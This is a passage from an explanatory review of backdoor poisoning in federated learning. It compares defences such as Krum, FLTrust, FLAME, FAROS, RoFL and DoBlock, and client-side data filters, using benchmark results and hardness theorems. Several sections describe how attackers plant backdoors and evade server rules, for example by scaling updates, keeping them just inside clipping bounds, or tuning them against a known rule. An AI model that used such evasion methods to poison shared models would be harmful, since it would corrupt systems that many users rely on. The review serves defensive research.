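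In the example, $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so each client's score is the sum of the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. Client A's nearest neighbours are C, at a squared distance of 0.05, and B, at 0.08, so A scores 0.13. B scores 0.21, C 0.22, D 0.33 and E 37.68. A has the lowest score, so Krum selects its update, (1.0, 0.2). The 0.2 in the second parameter comes only from A, not from the attacker.

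Counting only an update's near neighbours prevents a form of collusion. If the server instead chose the update closest to all the others, one attacker could send an update extremely far from the rest to shift the group's centre, and a second could place its update at the new centre and be chosen.

The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, which five clients with one attacker just satisfy. It also requires honest updates that resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues treat them as independent draws from one distribution whose average is the true gradient $g$. The typical distance of an honest update from $g$ has to be smaller than $\lVert g\rVert / \eta$, where

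$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

For five clients and one attacker, $\eta$ is about 4.2, so honest updates may differ from the true gradient by a little under a quarter of its length. The four honest clients above barely meet this condition if their average is taken as the true gradient. For 100 clients and ten attackers, $\eta$ is about 21, and the limit falls to less than a twentieth. Clients can get closer to meeting the condition by computing each update from more examples, but this removes only random variation, not the differences between clients that hold different kinds of data.

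*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) later relaxed the limit on the number of attackers, giving a slightly modified version of Krum a guarantee that holds when fewer than half of the clients are attackers. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, the constant in that guarantee is $6\left(1 + f/(n-2f)\right)$, where lower is better. Among five clients, it is 8 with one attacker and 18 with two.

Krum can also fail completely. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes a federation of ten clients in which the attacker only doubled its update and trained it to look inconspicuous. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Because Krum keeps only one update, no honest updates diluted the attacker's in those rounds. The model still did well on ordinary inputs. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates instead of keeping one.

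### Comparing updates with one the server trusts

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare clients with each other, so they fail when most clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues argue that such rules lack a root of trust, because any client could be malicious as far as the server can tell. In their method, FLTrust, the operator provides one by collecting a small clean dataset, of perhaps 100 examples, and the server trains on it in every round, as a client would. For a keyboard model, the operator can have its employees type the text, as Google did for Gboard.

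The server's own update $\Delta_0$ then serves as the standard. Each client receives a trust score, the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

$$T_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

An update in the same direction as the server's scores 1, and one at a right angle or more scores 0. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and averages them by trust:

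$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

If the server's update in the example is (1.0, 0.0), the honest clients score between 0.96 and 1, and E scores 0.6. After rescaling, E's update is (0.6, 0.8) and carries 13% of the total weight. The weighted average is (0.93, 0.11).

| Rule | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
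| Average of the four honest clients | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all five | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Norm clipping at 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| FLTrust | 0.93 | 0.11 |

Every rule cuts the change in the second parameter to a quarter or less of what plain averaging allows. But the example favours the defender, because E's update is four times as long as any honest one.

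FLTrust doesn't assume that most clients are honest, but it does assume that the trusted data is clean and doesn't differ too much from the clients' data as a whole. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes that the trusted data and all client data come from one distribution. It also assumes that the loss function has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks. In their experiments on handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4% when 60% of the clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust. FedAvg had the same error rate without an attack. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

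Those figures measure overall error, since both attacks were meant to ruin the model. Cao and colleagues also tested the standard backdoor attack with enlarged updates and report that FLTrust withstood it. They did not design a backdoor attack against FLTrust, so the result for adaptive attacks doesn't carry over directly to backdoors.

### Clustering, clipping and noise together

In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) combine several of these ideas. They concede that no server can detect every backdoored model, because attackers who control the training also control how far their model differs from the others in direction and length. Their method therefore uses three steps, each of which handles what the previous one misses.

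First, the server measures the angle between every pair of models that the clients return and groups those that point in similar directions. It drops models that fit no group as outliers. The server does not set the number of groups in advance, because an attacker could then plant that many different backdoors at once, and at least one would probably share a group with honest models.

Next, the server clips the remaining models to a limit that it recalculates each round. This counters attackers who kept the direction of their update normal but made it larger. Finally, the server adds random noise to drown out backdoors that looked normal in both direction and size. Noise alone would have to be strong enough to ruin the model. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues argue that the first two steps reduce the noise required, and they derive a formula for how much is enough.

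FLAME assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious but makes no assumption about how the clients' data are distributed. It gives every client equal weight, so a client can't gain influence by claiming a larger dataset. The researchers also built a version that uses cryptography to carry out these steps without revealing individual updates to the server. In their tests on images, word prediction and intrusion detection for household devices, FLAME removed backdoors with negligible loss of accuracy.

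### The BackFed tests

Most defences appear to work well in the paper that introduces them. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *BackFed* that researchers had tested attacks and defences with different numbers of clients, different mixtures of data and sometimes faulty code, which made the results hard to compare. They built a common test bed and ran the main methods on it.

The image tests use two datasets. CIFAR-10 is divided unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, 30 of whom take part in each round. The attacker controls 10% of the clients and poisons 20 of the 64 examples in each of their training batches. The attack begins after the model has finished learning and lasts for 300 rounds. Malicious clients take part whenever the server selects them. The server has no clean data, so the tests leave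 out FLTrust. Dao and colleagues consider such data contrary to the privacy that federated learning promises, but a hundred sentences typed by employees would not expose any client.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The first four columns are averages over the last 30 rounds of the long attack. The last column is for a one-time attack with enlarged updates.

| Server rule | Fixed trigger | Split trigger | Rare inputs | A3FL | One-time, fixed trigger |
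|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 75.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | not tested |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | not tested |

Norm clipping and the trimmed mean, two server rules that need little computation, almost completely stop the one-time attack that alarmed researchers in 2018. They do far less against attackers who send modest updates over many rounds. Dao and colleagues explain that only part of each malicious client's data is poisoned, so the client's update differs only slightly from an honest one.

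A fixed trigger worked better with the trimmed mean than with no defence. The step size the server uses to apply the combined update may partly explain this gap. The researchers set it to 0.1 for the rules that use one, and they show that small steps slow an attack but make the backdoor last longer. This would fit their measurements after the attack ended, when the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under FedAvg but only 20 under the trimmed mean.

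FLAME's result contradicts its original paper. Only 4.1% of the updates it removed in the fixed-trigger test were malicious, whereas at least 10% would have been if it had picked clients at random. Removing mostly honest clients increased the attackers' share of the remaining updates. On FEMNIST, it caught 69% of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger, but it also removed 39% of the honest ones in rounds without an attacker. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping step depends heavily on its settings and could misjudge honest clients if poorly tuned. Their result is therefore evidence against FLAME as they configured it, and perhaps weaker evidence against the method in general.

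Krum did best against the long attacks, and the benchmark paper describes it as reliable there, but its results were mixed. On FEMNIST, Krum reduced the success rate of a fixed trigger from 65.2% to 0.2% and that of A3FL from 60.1% to 3.4%, but the rare-input attack succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% with no defence. Krum also failed to stop the one-time attack on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the enlarged updates lying close to one another, which gives them low scores. The researchers also gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would have.

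One attack, IBA, defeated nearly every rule. It uses a trained generator to compute the trigger, and on CIFAR-10 its success rate was 100% under every rule in the table. However, the computed trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had started poisoning. Some of the attack's success therefore does not come from a backdoor, and a rule that only screens updates can't prevent that part.

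### What the rules cost in clean accuracy

A defence that stops backdoors is of little use if it makes the model much less accurate. Dao and colleagues also trained models from scratch under each rule with no attacker present. Their table doesn't name the dataset, but it appears with the FEMNIST results. FedAvg reached a clean accuracy of 74.8%. Norm clipping lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, the trimmed mean by 4.0, Krum by 6.6 and the median by 20.7. In a separate list, FLAME reached 72.6% and Multi-Krum 72.5%, a little over two points below FedAvg if the dataset is the same.

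Against a long attack with a fixed trigger, the trimmed mean and FLAME failed on CIFAR-10, where attack success was higher with them than without. Norm clipping barely helped, though it reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The median was useless on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST it cut attack success from 65.2% to 26.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 20 points, which would rule it out for most purposes. Krum gave substantial protection, with a loss of clean accuracy that some operators might accept.

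A rule called robust learning rate had the most extreme trade-off. For each parameter, the server checks how many clients agree on the direction of change and reverses the step if too few do. On FEMNIST, this rule cut the success rate of every attack except IBA to 0.3% or less, but clean accuracy fell to 27.9%, so the model had lost most of its ability to do the ordinary task.

### FAROS and the newest filters

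More recent work tries to avoid this drawback by making malicious updates easier to recognise before the server removes them. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 method called Scope. The server normalises the updates, then raises the size of every entry to a power $\varphi$, keeping its sign. With $\varphi = 2$, an entry that was three times as large as another becomes nine times as large. An update that concentrates its change on a few parameters, as a backdoor may, then stands out more.

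In Scope the power is fixed, so an attacker can tune its update to suit it. FAROS recalculates the power in each round from the variance $D_t$ of the clients' angular distances from their common average:

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-k D_t}$$

If the updates are close together, any attack must be well hidden, so the server magnifies the differences between them strongly. If the updates are widely scattered, it magnifies the differences less, to avoid excluding honest clients with unusual data. The server then finds a small core of clients whose updates agree best with everyone else's, averages the core's updates, and accepts the clients whose updates are closest to that average. The method assumes that most of the clients selected in each round are honest.

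Hu and colleagues tested FAROS on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits with 200 clients, 20 per round. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of model replacement from 65.2% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. The success rate of a rare-input attack that kept its updates close to the shared model fell from 63.7% to 2.7%, and clean accuracy dropped by 2.3 points. In the same test, clipping with weak noise reduced the rare-input attack's success rate to 15.8% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. With Multi-Krum, the attack's success rate was 56.7%. On the digits, FAROS kept the success rates of all three attacks below 4% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

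If these results hold up, a server can stop strong attacks with almost no downside. They need independent confirmation first, because several figures in the paper's text don't match its table. For example, the text gives 4.67% for the rare-input attack on CIFAR-10, but the table gives 2.67%. For Multi-Krum against another attack, the text gives 46.76% and the table 26.76%. Adding either of the two new components to Scope by itself made the rare-input attack more successful than it was against plain Scope, and only adding both made it less successful. The researchers describe A3FL in their review of earlier attacks but did not test FAROS against it or any other computed trigger.

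## The case that the server sees too little

FAROS, like Krum and FLAME, first compares individual clients' updates. Critics doubt that a server can rely on such comparisons, and some also cite mathematical results on how hard it is to detect a backdoor at all.

### Secure aggregation hides individual updates

In the earlier example with five clients, secure aggregation would show the server only the total, (7.0, 4.0), from which it could work out the average, (1.4, 0.8). Five honest clients that each sent (1.4, 0.8) would produce the same total. The server could not take a median, look for close neighbours or shorten the one long update, because each of these steps requires the individual updates.

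An operator could leave secure aggregation off, but the server could then read every update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites research that reconstructed clients' private examples from such updates.

In principle, cryptography can apply any rule to hidden updates. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. Lycklama and colleagues consider it too inefficient for most robust aggregation in large federations. Dividing the server's work among several servers allows more efficient protocols, but clients must then trust these servers not to collude, and the researchers doubt that operators can arrange this in practice.

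Their own system, RoFL, keeps a single server and checks something simpler, the size of each update. Along with its masked update, a client sends a commitment to each entry, a sealed number that the server cannot open and the client cannot later change. For client $i$'s change $\Delta w_i$ to one parameter, and a secret random number $r_i$, the commitment is

$$C_i = g^{\Delta w_i}\, h^{r_i}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying all the clients' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their changes:

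$$\prod_i C_i = g^{\sum_i \Delta w_i}\; h^{\sum_i r_i}$$

The server compares this product with the sum it obtained through secure aggregation, so a client cannot commit to one update and send another. The client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed values stay within an agreed bound, which reveals nothing else about them. According to the overview *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the proof's size grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters, but the time to produce and check it grows linearly.

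In the example, client E would have to shorten its update to the bound of 1.25 to pass, so RoFL has the same effect as ordinary norm clipping. RoFL does not check the direction of an update or whether the client computed it from honest data.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much protection a bound gives by running attacks with one malicious client alongside 29 or 39 honest ones. The attacker tried to make the model read ordinary handwritten sevens as ones, or classify green cars in CIFAR-10 as birds. With no bound, it planted either backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update by a factor of 30 or 100. A bound of 4 for the digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 prevented this, even when the attacker used one of three methods adapted to the bound, including Neurotoxin. An attacker who took part in every round kept the attack success rate above 95% on the digits and 80% on CIFAR-10. Bounds of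 1 and 5 stopped that attack too, with hardly any loss of clean accuracy.

The bounds were much less effective against backdoors for rare inputs, such as the Southwest planes labelled as trucks. Lycklama and colleagues attribute this to the many small groups of unusual examples in real datasets, which a model has to memorise to handle well. A model that can learn about an unusual kind of plane from a few honest clients can probably also learn a false label for another kind from a few malicious ones.

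Other protocols let the server check more. EIFFeL, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2021, can enforce any public rule that applies to one update at a time, such as a limit on the angle between an update and a reference published by the server. It cannot enforce Krum, which compares clients' updates with each other. SAFELearning, also from 2021, sorts the clients into random groups and lets the server inspect each group's combined model. If A and B form one group in the example, and C, D and E the other, the group averages are (1.1, 0.1) and (1.6, 1.27). The server can detect a problem in the second group but not which client caused it, so removing the attacker means removing C and D as well.

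Group inspection also needs enough clean groups for comparison. If 10% of clients are malicious and each group has ten members, only about 35% of the groups contain no attacker, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Smaller groups are more likely to be clean, but they give each client less privacy, and a client alone in a group has no privacy from the server.

### Honest updates that look malicious

Even a server that can read every update must decide which are suspicious. Most rules that compare clients assume honest updates resemble each other, an assumption that is less reliable when clients' data are non-IID.

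Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, studied the effect by limiting how many classes each client held. They measured the unevenness with an index:

$$HI(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C_{\max}-1}$$

Here $c$ is the largest number of classes a client may hold, and $C_{\max}$ is the number of classes in the dataset. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the index is 0 if clients may hold all ten, 0.89 if they may hold two and 1 if they may hold only one. Half of the clients in each round were malicious, and they added the trigger to half of their examples.

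As clients' data became more uneven, the attack success rate fell and varied more between runs. The researchers suggest that the skewed features of a client's own data obscured the trigger. Uneven data hindered the attack less when the attackers concentrated their poisoned examples at the end of local training, where later batches could not overwrite their effect.

Uneven data also made the attackers harder to detect. For each client, Zawad and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the last layer of its model and that of the previous shared model. Honest clients' similarity fell as the data became more uneven, and it could fall below that of malicious clients. A server that dropped the least similar models would then drop honest ones first. The attack success rates in this study are a poor guide to ordinary federations, where few people expect half of the clients to be malicious.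 The similarity result depends much less on that share, because it mainly concerns how far honest clients' models diverge.

Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, likewise blame non-IID data for the failure of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean against backdoors. Their own defence runs after training, when clients help the server choose which neurons to prune.

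Rules that reject unusual updates can also exclude honest clients. Wang and colleagues divided their pictures of Southwest planes among an attacker and ten honest clients and recorded whose updates the server accepted. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum accepted some, but only when several of the honest clients with these pictures took part in the same round. A rule that stops the attack this way also prevents the model from learning to label the planes correctly.

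### DoBlock and the end of the shared model

One response is to stop sending full models to the server. *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies domain skew, in which the same label covers things that look different on different clients. One of its two datasets combines four collections of digits, from scanned handwriting to photographs of house numbers. The other contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Twenty clients took part in each of the 200 rounds, and the 40% that were malicious poisoned half of their data during the last 100.

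Existing defences did badly. On the digits, a fixed trigger had an average attack success rate of 99.4% under FedAvg, 98.6% under Multi-Krum and 95.9% under FLAME. The lowest rate among the twelve existing defences was 32.1%, but that defence's clean accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 82.0% for FedAvg. On the pictures, the best existing defence reduced attack success to 12.0% but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

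In DoBlock, each client keeps its own classifier, the model that links images to labels, and shares only a small module, the domain infuser, which adjusts an image's style, such as its brightness, contrast and texture. In each round, a client trains the infuser with the classifier fixed, then trains the classifier with the infuser fixed. It sends the infuser to the server, which averages the infusers from all clients as FedAvg would average full models. To classify an image, a client passes it through the shared infuser and then through its own classifier.

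With this design, attack success on honest clients was 0.7% on the digits and 2.2% on the pictures. Clean accuracy rose to 90.2% and 92.3%, higher than with any existing method in the comparison.

The low attack success rates are unsurprising, because honest clients never receive anything from the attacker's classifier. A backdoor could reach them only through the infuser, which Tan and colleagues argue is too simple to link a trigger to a label. But clients train the infuser partly on labels, and it outputs an altered version of the input. An attacker might be able to train it to change triggered images so that other clients' classifiers mistake them for the target class. The eight attacks in the main tests don't rule this out, because they were all designed for ordinary federated learning.

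DoBlock also gives up the single shared model that federated learning is meant to produce. Each client needs enough labelled data to train its own classifier, and accuracy fell when the researchers divided the same data among more clients. DoBlock may suit a few hospitals but not phones with a handful of examples each. The main comparison leaves out clients that train alone, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy the shared infuser adds.

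The server rules' poor performance is the more important result for the dispute over them, but it needs some caution too. FLTrust's clean accuracy on the digits was 11.9%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that its settings did not suit the test. The main tables also contain no results for the same rules on uniform data, so readers cannot separate the effect of domain skew from that of having 40% attackers.

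Defenders of server rules can reply that some measures, such as norm clipping, treat all clients alike. Another such measure makes each client wait before it takes part again, so that any backdoor has time to fade from the model. Zawad and colleagues report that lengthening the wait from 10 to 20 rounds cut attack success on handwritten characters from 87% to 16%. The waiting rule would work under secure aggregation, but this result is hard to interpret because the federation they describe has 179 clients and uses 17 per round, so it would run out of eligible clients after ten rounds.

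### Attackers who know the rule

Any server rule must accept some updates, or the model would learn nothing. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore search among the acceptable updates for the one that does the most harm. If the server limits the length of updates, the attacker sends one exactly at the limit. If the server keeps the updates that lie closest together, the attacker can blend a malicious update with an honest-looking one until it passes. The attacker also needs a good estimate of what honest clients will send.

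*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests a version of this idea against 13 server rules, including plain averaging. The attack starts from an ordinary-looking update near the edge of what the rule accepts and shifts its direction, so that the shared model drifts away over many rounds. On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the 1,000 clients taking part in each round, the model's error rate reached 90% under seven rules, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. It was 84% under the median and 46% under Multi-Krum. Only FLAME and RoseAgg kept it below 20%, and both did so on all three datasets.

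The paper calls this error rate the attack success rate, but the attack plants no backdoor. It ruins the whole model, which an operator would notice. The results show that updates can pass a rule and still do great harm, but not how well a backdoor would survive the same rules. The success of FLAME also depended on the attack, since an older attack, FedPerturb, raised FLAME's error rate on CIFAR-10 to 76.5%.

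Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested backdoors directly. They describe an attack by the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{u}_{\text{honest}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{u}_{\text{malicious}}\right] \right\rVert_2$$

In the example with five clients, this distance is about 4.5 for client E's original update and 1.0 for the shortened one. Robust aggregation works best when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates stand out or the server shrinks them. Fine-tuning, in which the server trains the combined model further on clean data, works best when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor is easy to erase.

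Suppose a server rule stops every attack with a distance above $\delta_1$, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a distance below $\delta_2$. An attacker who faces both can succeed only at a distance between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. If $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$, no attack works. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences achieve this.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attacker knew the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending its own. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated each rule, first with the rule alone and then with fine-tuning added. An attack counted as successful if its success rate was above about 50%. Where eight malicious clients could not defeat a rule, the last two columns give the results with eight.

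| Server rule | Attackers needed, rule alone | Attack success, rule alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success, with fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
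| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Median of means averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages. Multi-Metrics combines three measures of distance and keeps the 30% of updates with the lowest scores. Fine-tuning alone failed against one attacker. The researchers designed attacks on 13 defences but ran only seven of them, so their claim to have broken all 13 is partly a prediction.

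The result for norm clipping seems to contradict RoFL's, where bounds stopped a single attacker in every round. The attacker here had a slightly larger share, one in 20 rather than one in 30 or 40, and knew the honest updates. The type of backdoor may matter more. Lycklama and colleagues used unaltered pictures of common things, which honest clients can also have, with correct labels. Fenaux and colleagues appear to have used an added pattern, which no honest client's data would contradict.

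Their paper calls the three combinations that withstood eight attackers "undefeated". That overstates their success, since 14–36% of triggered images still produced the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy was also 5 to 10 points below that of an undefended model under the same attack. When the researchers divided the data unevenly, attack success stayed at 13–38%, but clean accuracy fell to 70–74%.

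The combinations were also tested against attacks designed only for the server rule. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the rule is also the best on the combination, because it moves as far from the honest updates as the rule allows. This argument holds only if distance alone determines whether fine-tuning can remove a backdoor. Neurotoxin gives some reason to doubt this, since it makes a backdoor more durable by choosing which parameters to change. Neurotoxin failed against all three combinations, but the version tested was not adapted to the server rule.

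These results still give people who favour server-side defences a reasonable answer. A defence that can hold attack success below 40% against eight attackers in 20, all with perfect knowledge of the honest updates, would probably do better against ordinary attackers. However, it needs clean data, which in the main tests meant 2,000 images, slightly less than one client's share. It is also hard to combine with secure aggregation, because Krum and Multi-Metrics need individual updates. Norm clipping, the easiest rule to enforce under encryption, failed against four attackers even with fine-tuning.

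### Mathematical limits on detection

Wang and colleagues also gave theoretical reasons to expect that backdoors are hard to prevent and detect. The first involves adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer, even if nobody tampered with its training.

Their theorem covers fully connected networks with weight matrices of norm at most 1 and ReLU activations, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Let $D$ be a set of ordinary examples and $D_{\text{edge}}$ a set of rare inputs with the attacker's labels. The theorem assumes that every rare input can be changed by less than $\varepsilon$ so that the existing network gives it the attacker's label. It also assumes that, at some layer $l$, the network's internal responses to all the examples in both sets are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the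 others.

Under these assumptions, a backdoor exists that changes only layer $l$. It gives the attacker's label on every rare input, leaves the answers on $D$ as they were, and satisfies

$$\lVert W_l - W'_l \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

Here $W_l$ and $W'_l$ are the layer's weights before and after the change, and $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of responses, which is close to zero when the responses are almost linearly dependent. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 rare inputs and $\rho_l = 2$, a weight change of at most 0.5 is enough. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the change. This bound grows as the rare inputs get closer to ordinary ones, which favours rare inputs that look unlike the ordinary data.

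A network with no backdoor within this distance could not have these adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which they described in 2020 as a major open problem.

The second assumption, that the responses are linearly independent, can hold only if the layer has at least as many units as there are examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that means at least 50,000 units. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. An attacker still has to move the shared model to those weights through an average that the server controls.

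Wang and colleagues also study how hard it is to detect a backdoor in a finished model. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with inputs between 0 and 1 agrees on every possible input with a function that gives the correct answers. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be true, into this question. No known method solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

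This result concerns the worst case. Some networks must be very hard to check, but the networks that real training produces may be easier, just as computers routinely solve large 3-SAT puzzles that arise in practice. The check is also stricter than a defender needs, because any disagreement between $f$ and $g$ counts, even an ordinary mistake on one blurred photograph. A defender wants to know whether some trigger reliably produces the target class, and may be content to find most such triggers.

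The last result shows that a backdoor can be hidden from searches that follow gradients, the slopes that indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. If inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, there are networks $f$ and functions $g$ that differ only in a region whose share of all inputs is exponentially small in $n$. With 100 features, for example, only about one input in $10^{30}$ has every feature above 0.5. A ReLU network can be completely flat outside such a region, so a search that starts at random almost certainly finds no slope to follow.

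Wang and colleagues prove this by constructing a suitable pair. They do not show that training on poisoned examples leads to such a network, and photographs are far from uniformly distributed. A defender may also have more than gradients, such as the updates that led to the model. Norm clipping doesn't depend on detection, so neither hardness result rules it out. Wang and colleagues left open whether some defence could stop their attacks.

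### What follows for the inspection of data

Even if a server cannot reliably recognise malicious updates, advocates of client-side sanitisation need separate evidence that a filter on the client can recognise poisoned examples. Such a filter works before encryption, so secure aggregation doesn't hinder it, but the server's other difficulties may reappear on the client. An honest client's unusual photographs can look as suspicious as its updates, and an attacker with a copy of the filter can test poisoned examples against it in private.

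## The case for cleaning each client's data before training

People who favour cleaning the data argue that evidence of a backdoor attack is easier to find before training than after. A program that runs on the client can examine each training example together with its label. It might find that forty of a fleet's photographs labelled "speed limit" have a yellow square in the same place. After training, the effect of those forty photographs is spread across thousands of parameters as small changes, mixed with the effects of the fleet's ordinary pictures.

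In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Chen and Li (2026) make this case for models that classify text. A filter runs before local training starts, so it is compatible with secure aggregation, and the text never leaves the device. Chen and Li also object to rejecting suspicious clients, because the shared model then loses everything it could have learned from them. A filter discards some examples and lets the client train on the rest, which is clearly the better outcome when an honest fleet's contractor has mislabelled some photographs.

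Wehbi and colleagues also argue that defences that act during or after training can leave the shared model exposed to poisoned examples from the first rounds. A filter that runs before training can keep the backdoor out altogether if it finds the poisoned examples.

An operator can clean client data and still use robust aggregation. Chen and Li regard the two as complementary and expect cleaner data to make the server's job easier, though they have not tested the combination.

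### Early verdicts

Researchers at first thought federated learning ruled out this kind of defence. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reviewed methods that remove outliers from training data or search a trained model for signs of a backdoor. They concluded that none of these methods could work in federated learning, because the defender would have to inspect the clients' data or their models, and both are kept confidential. They added that an attacker who knows such a defence can evade it even in ordinary, centralised training.

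Sending the filter to the client answers the first of these objections but not the second, which applies wherever the filter runs.

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues were less categorical a year later in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. They left open whether researchers could adapt sanitisation to federated settings, and warned that even then it might fail against adaptive attacks. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) accepts sanitisation on the client as a defence, but only for cross-silo federations that strictly authenticate their members. Over six years, the main doubt shifted from whether anyone could inspect the data to whether the operator could trust the client to inspect it.

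### Filters built on the server

*Mitigating the Backdoor Attack by Federated Filters for Industrial IoT Applications* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2021) is an early proposal from research on connected industrial devices. The server builds several filters and sends them to the clients at random. The filters use explainable AI, methods that show which parts of an input led a model to its answer. If the answer depends on a small patch in the corner of an image, that patch may be a trigger.

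The random distribution is meant to stop advanced attackers from evading the defence. An attacker who has tested poisoned examples against one filter cannot be sure that another client's filter will let them through.

When a filter finds a suspicious input, the client blurs it and changes its label to make the example usable again. Hou and colleagues call this "blur-label-flipping". They report that the filters recognised backdoored inputs with up to 99% accuracy, and that after the repair a victim's local model classified suspicious samples with up to 88% accuracy.

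Chen and Li criticise this approach for its demands on the server, which needs additional backdoored models and many backdoored examples to train the filters. A filter trained on known triggers may also miss an unfamiliar one, and a defender rarely knows which trigger to expect.

### Grouping examples across clients

One defence for medical devices works without known triggers by comparing an image's appearance with its label. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) observe in *Try to Avoid Attacks* that the first layers of an image model respond to simple features such as strokes and edges. A handwritten 8 with a small trigger and the false label "2" still produces nearly the same responses in these layers as any other 8. If a program groups images by these responses, the poisoned image should fall among the eights, where its label stands out.

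The clients first agree on a common way to compute the features, which they learn through federated training. Each client then sorts its own images with k-means, a standard method that divides points into $k$ groups so that every point is close to the centre of its group. It minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i \in U_j} \lVert a_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ holds the features of image $i$, $U_j$ is the $j$-th group and $\mu_j$ is its centre. The number of groups equals the number of classes, so there are ten for digits. The clients send their centres to the server, which sorts them into $k$ common groups and returns the result. Each group takes the label that most of its images have, and the client removes the images that disagree. In a group of 95 images labelled "8" and five labelled "2", the client would drop the five.

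Exchanging centres lets a client with few examples benefit from groupings found in other clients' data. It also reveals more to the server than ordinary federated learning with secure aggregation, because each centre is an average of one client's features and the server needs to see the centres separately.

Chen, Gao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and small chest X-rays, using ten clients, eight of which took part in each round. They compared it with the server-side defences Krum, AUROR and FoolsGold. AUROR sorts updates into two groups and keeps the larger, while FoolsGold adjusts each client's weight based on how similar its updates are to those of other clients. The table gives the results for backdoor attacks as percentages.

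| Defence | Digits, attack success | Digits, clean accuracy | X-rays, attack success | X-rays, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROR | 22.5 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 76.1 |
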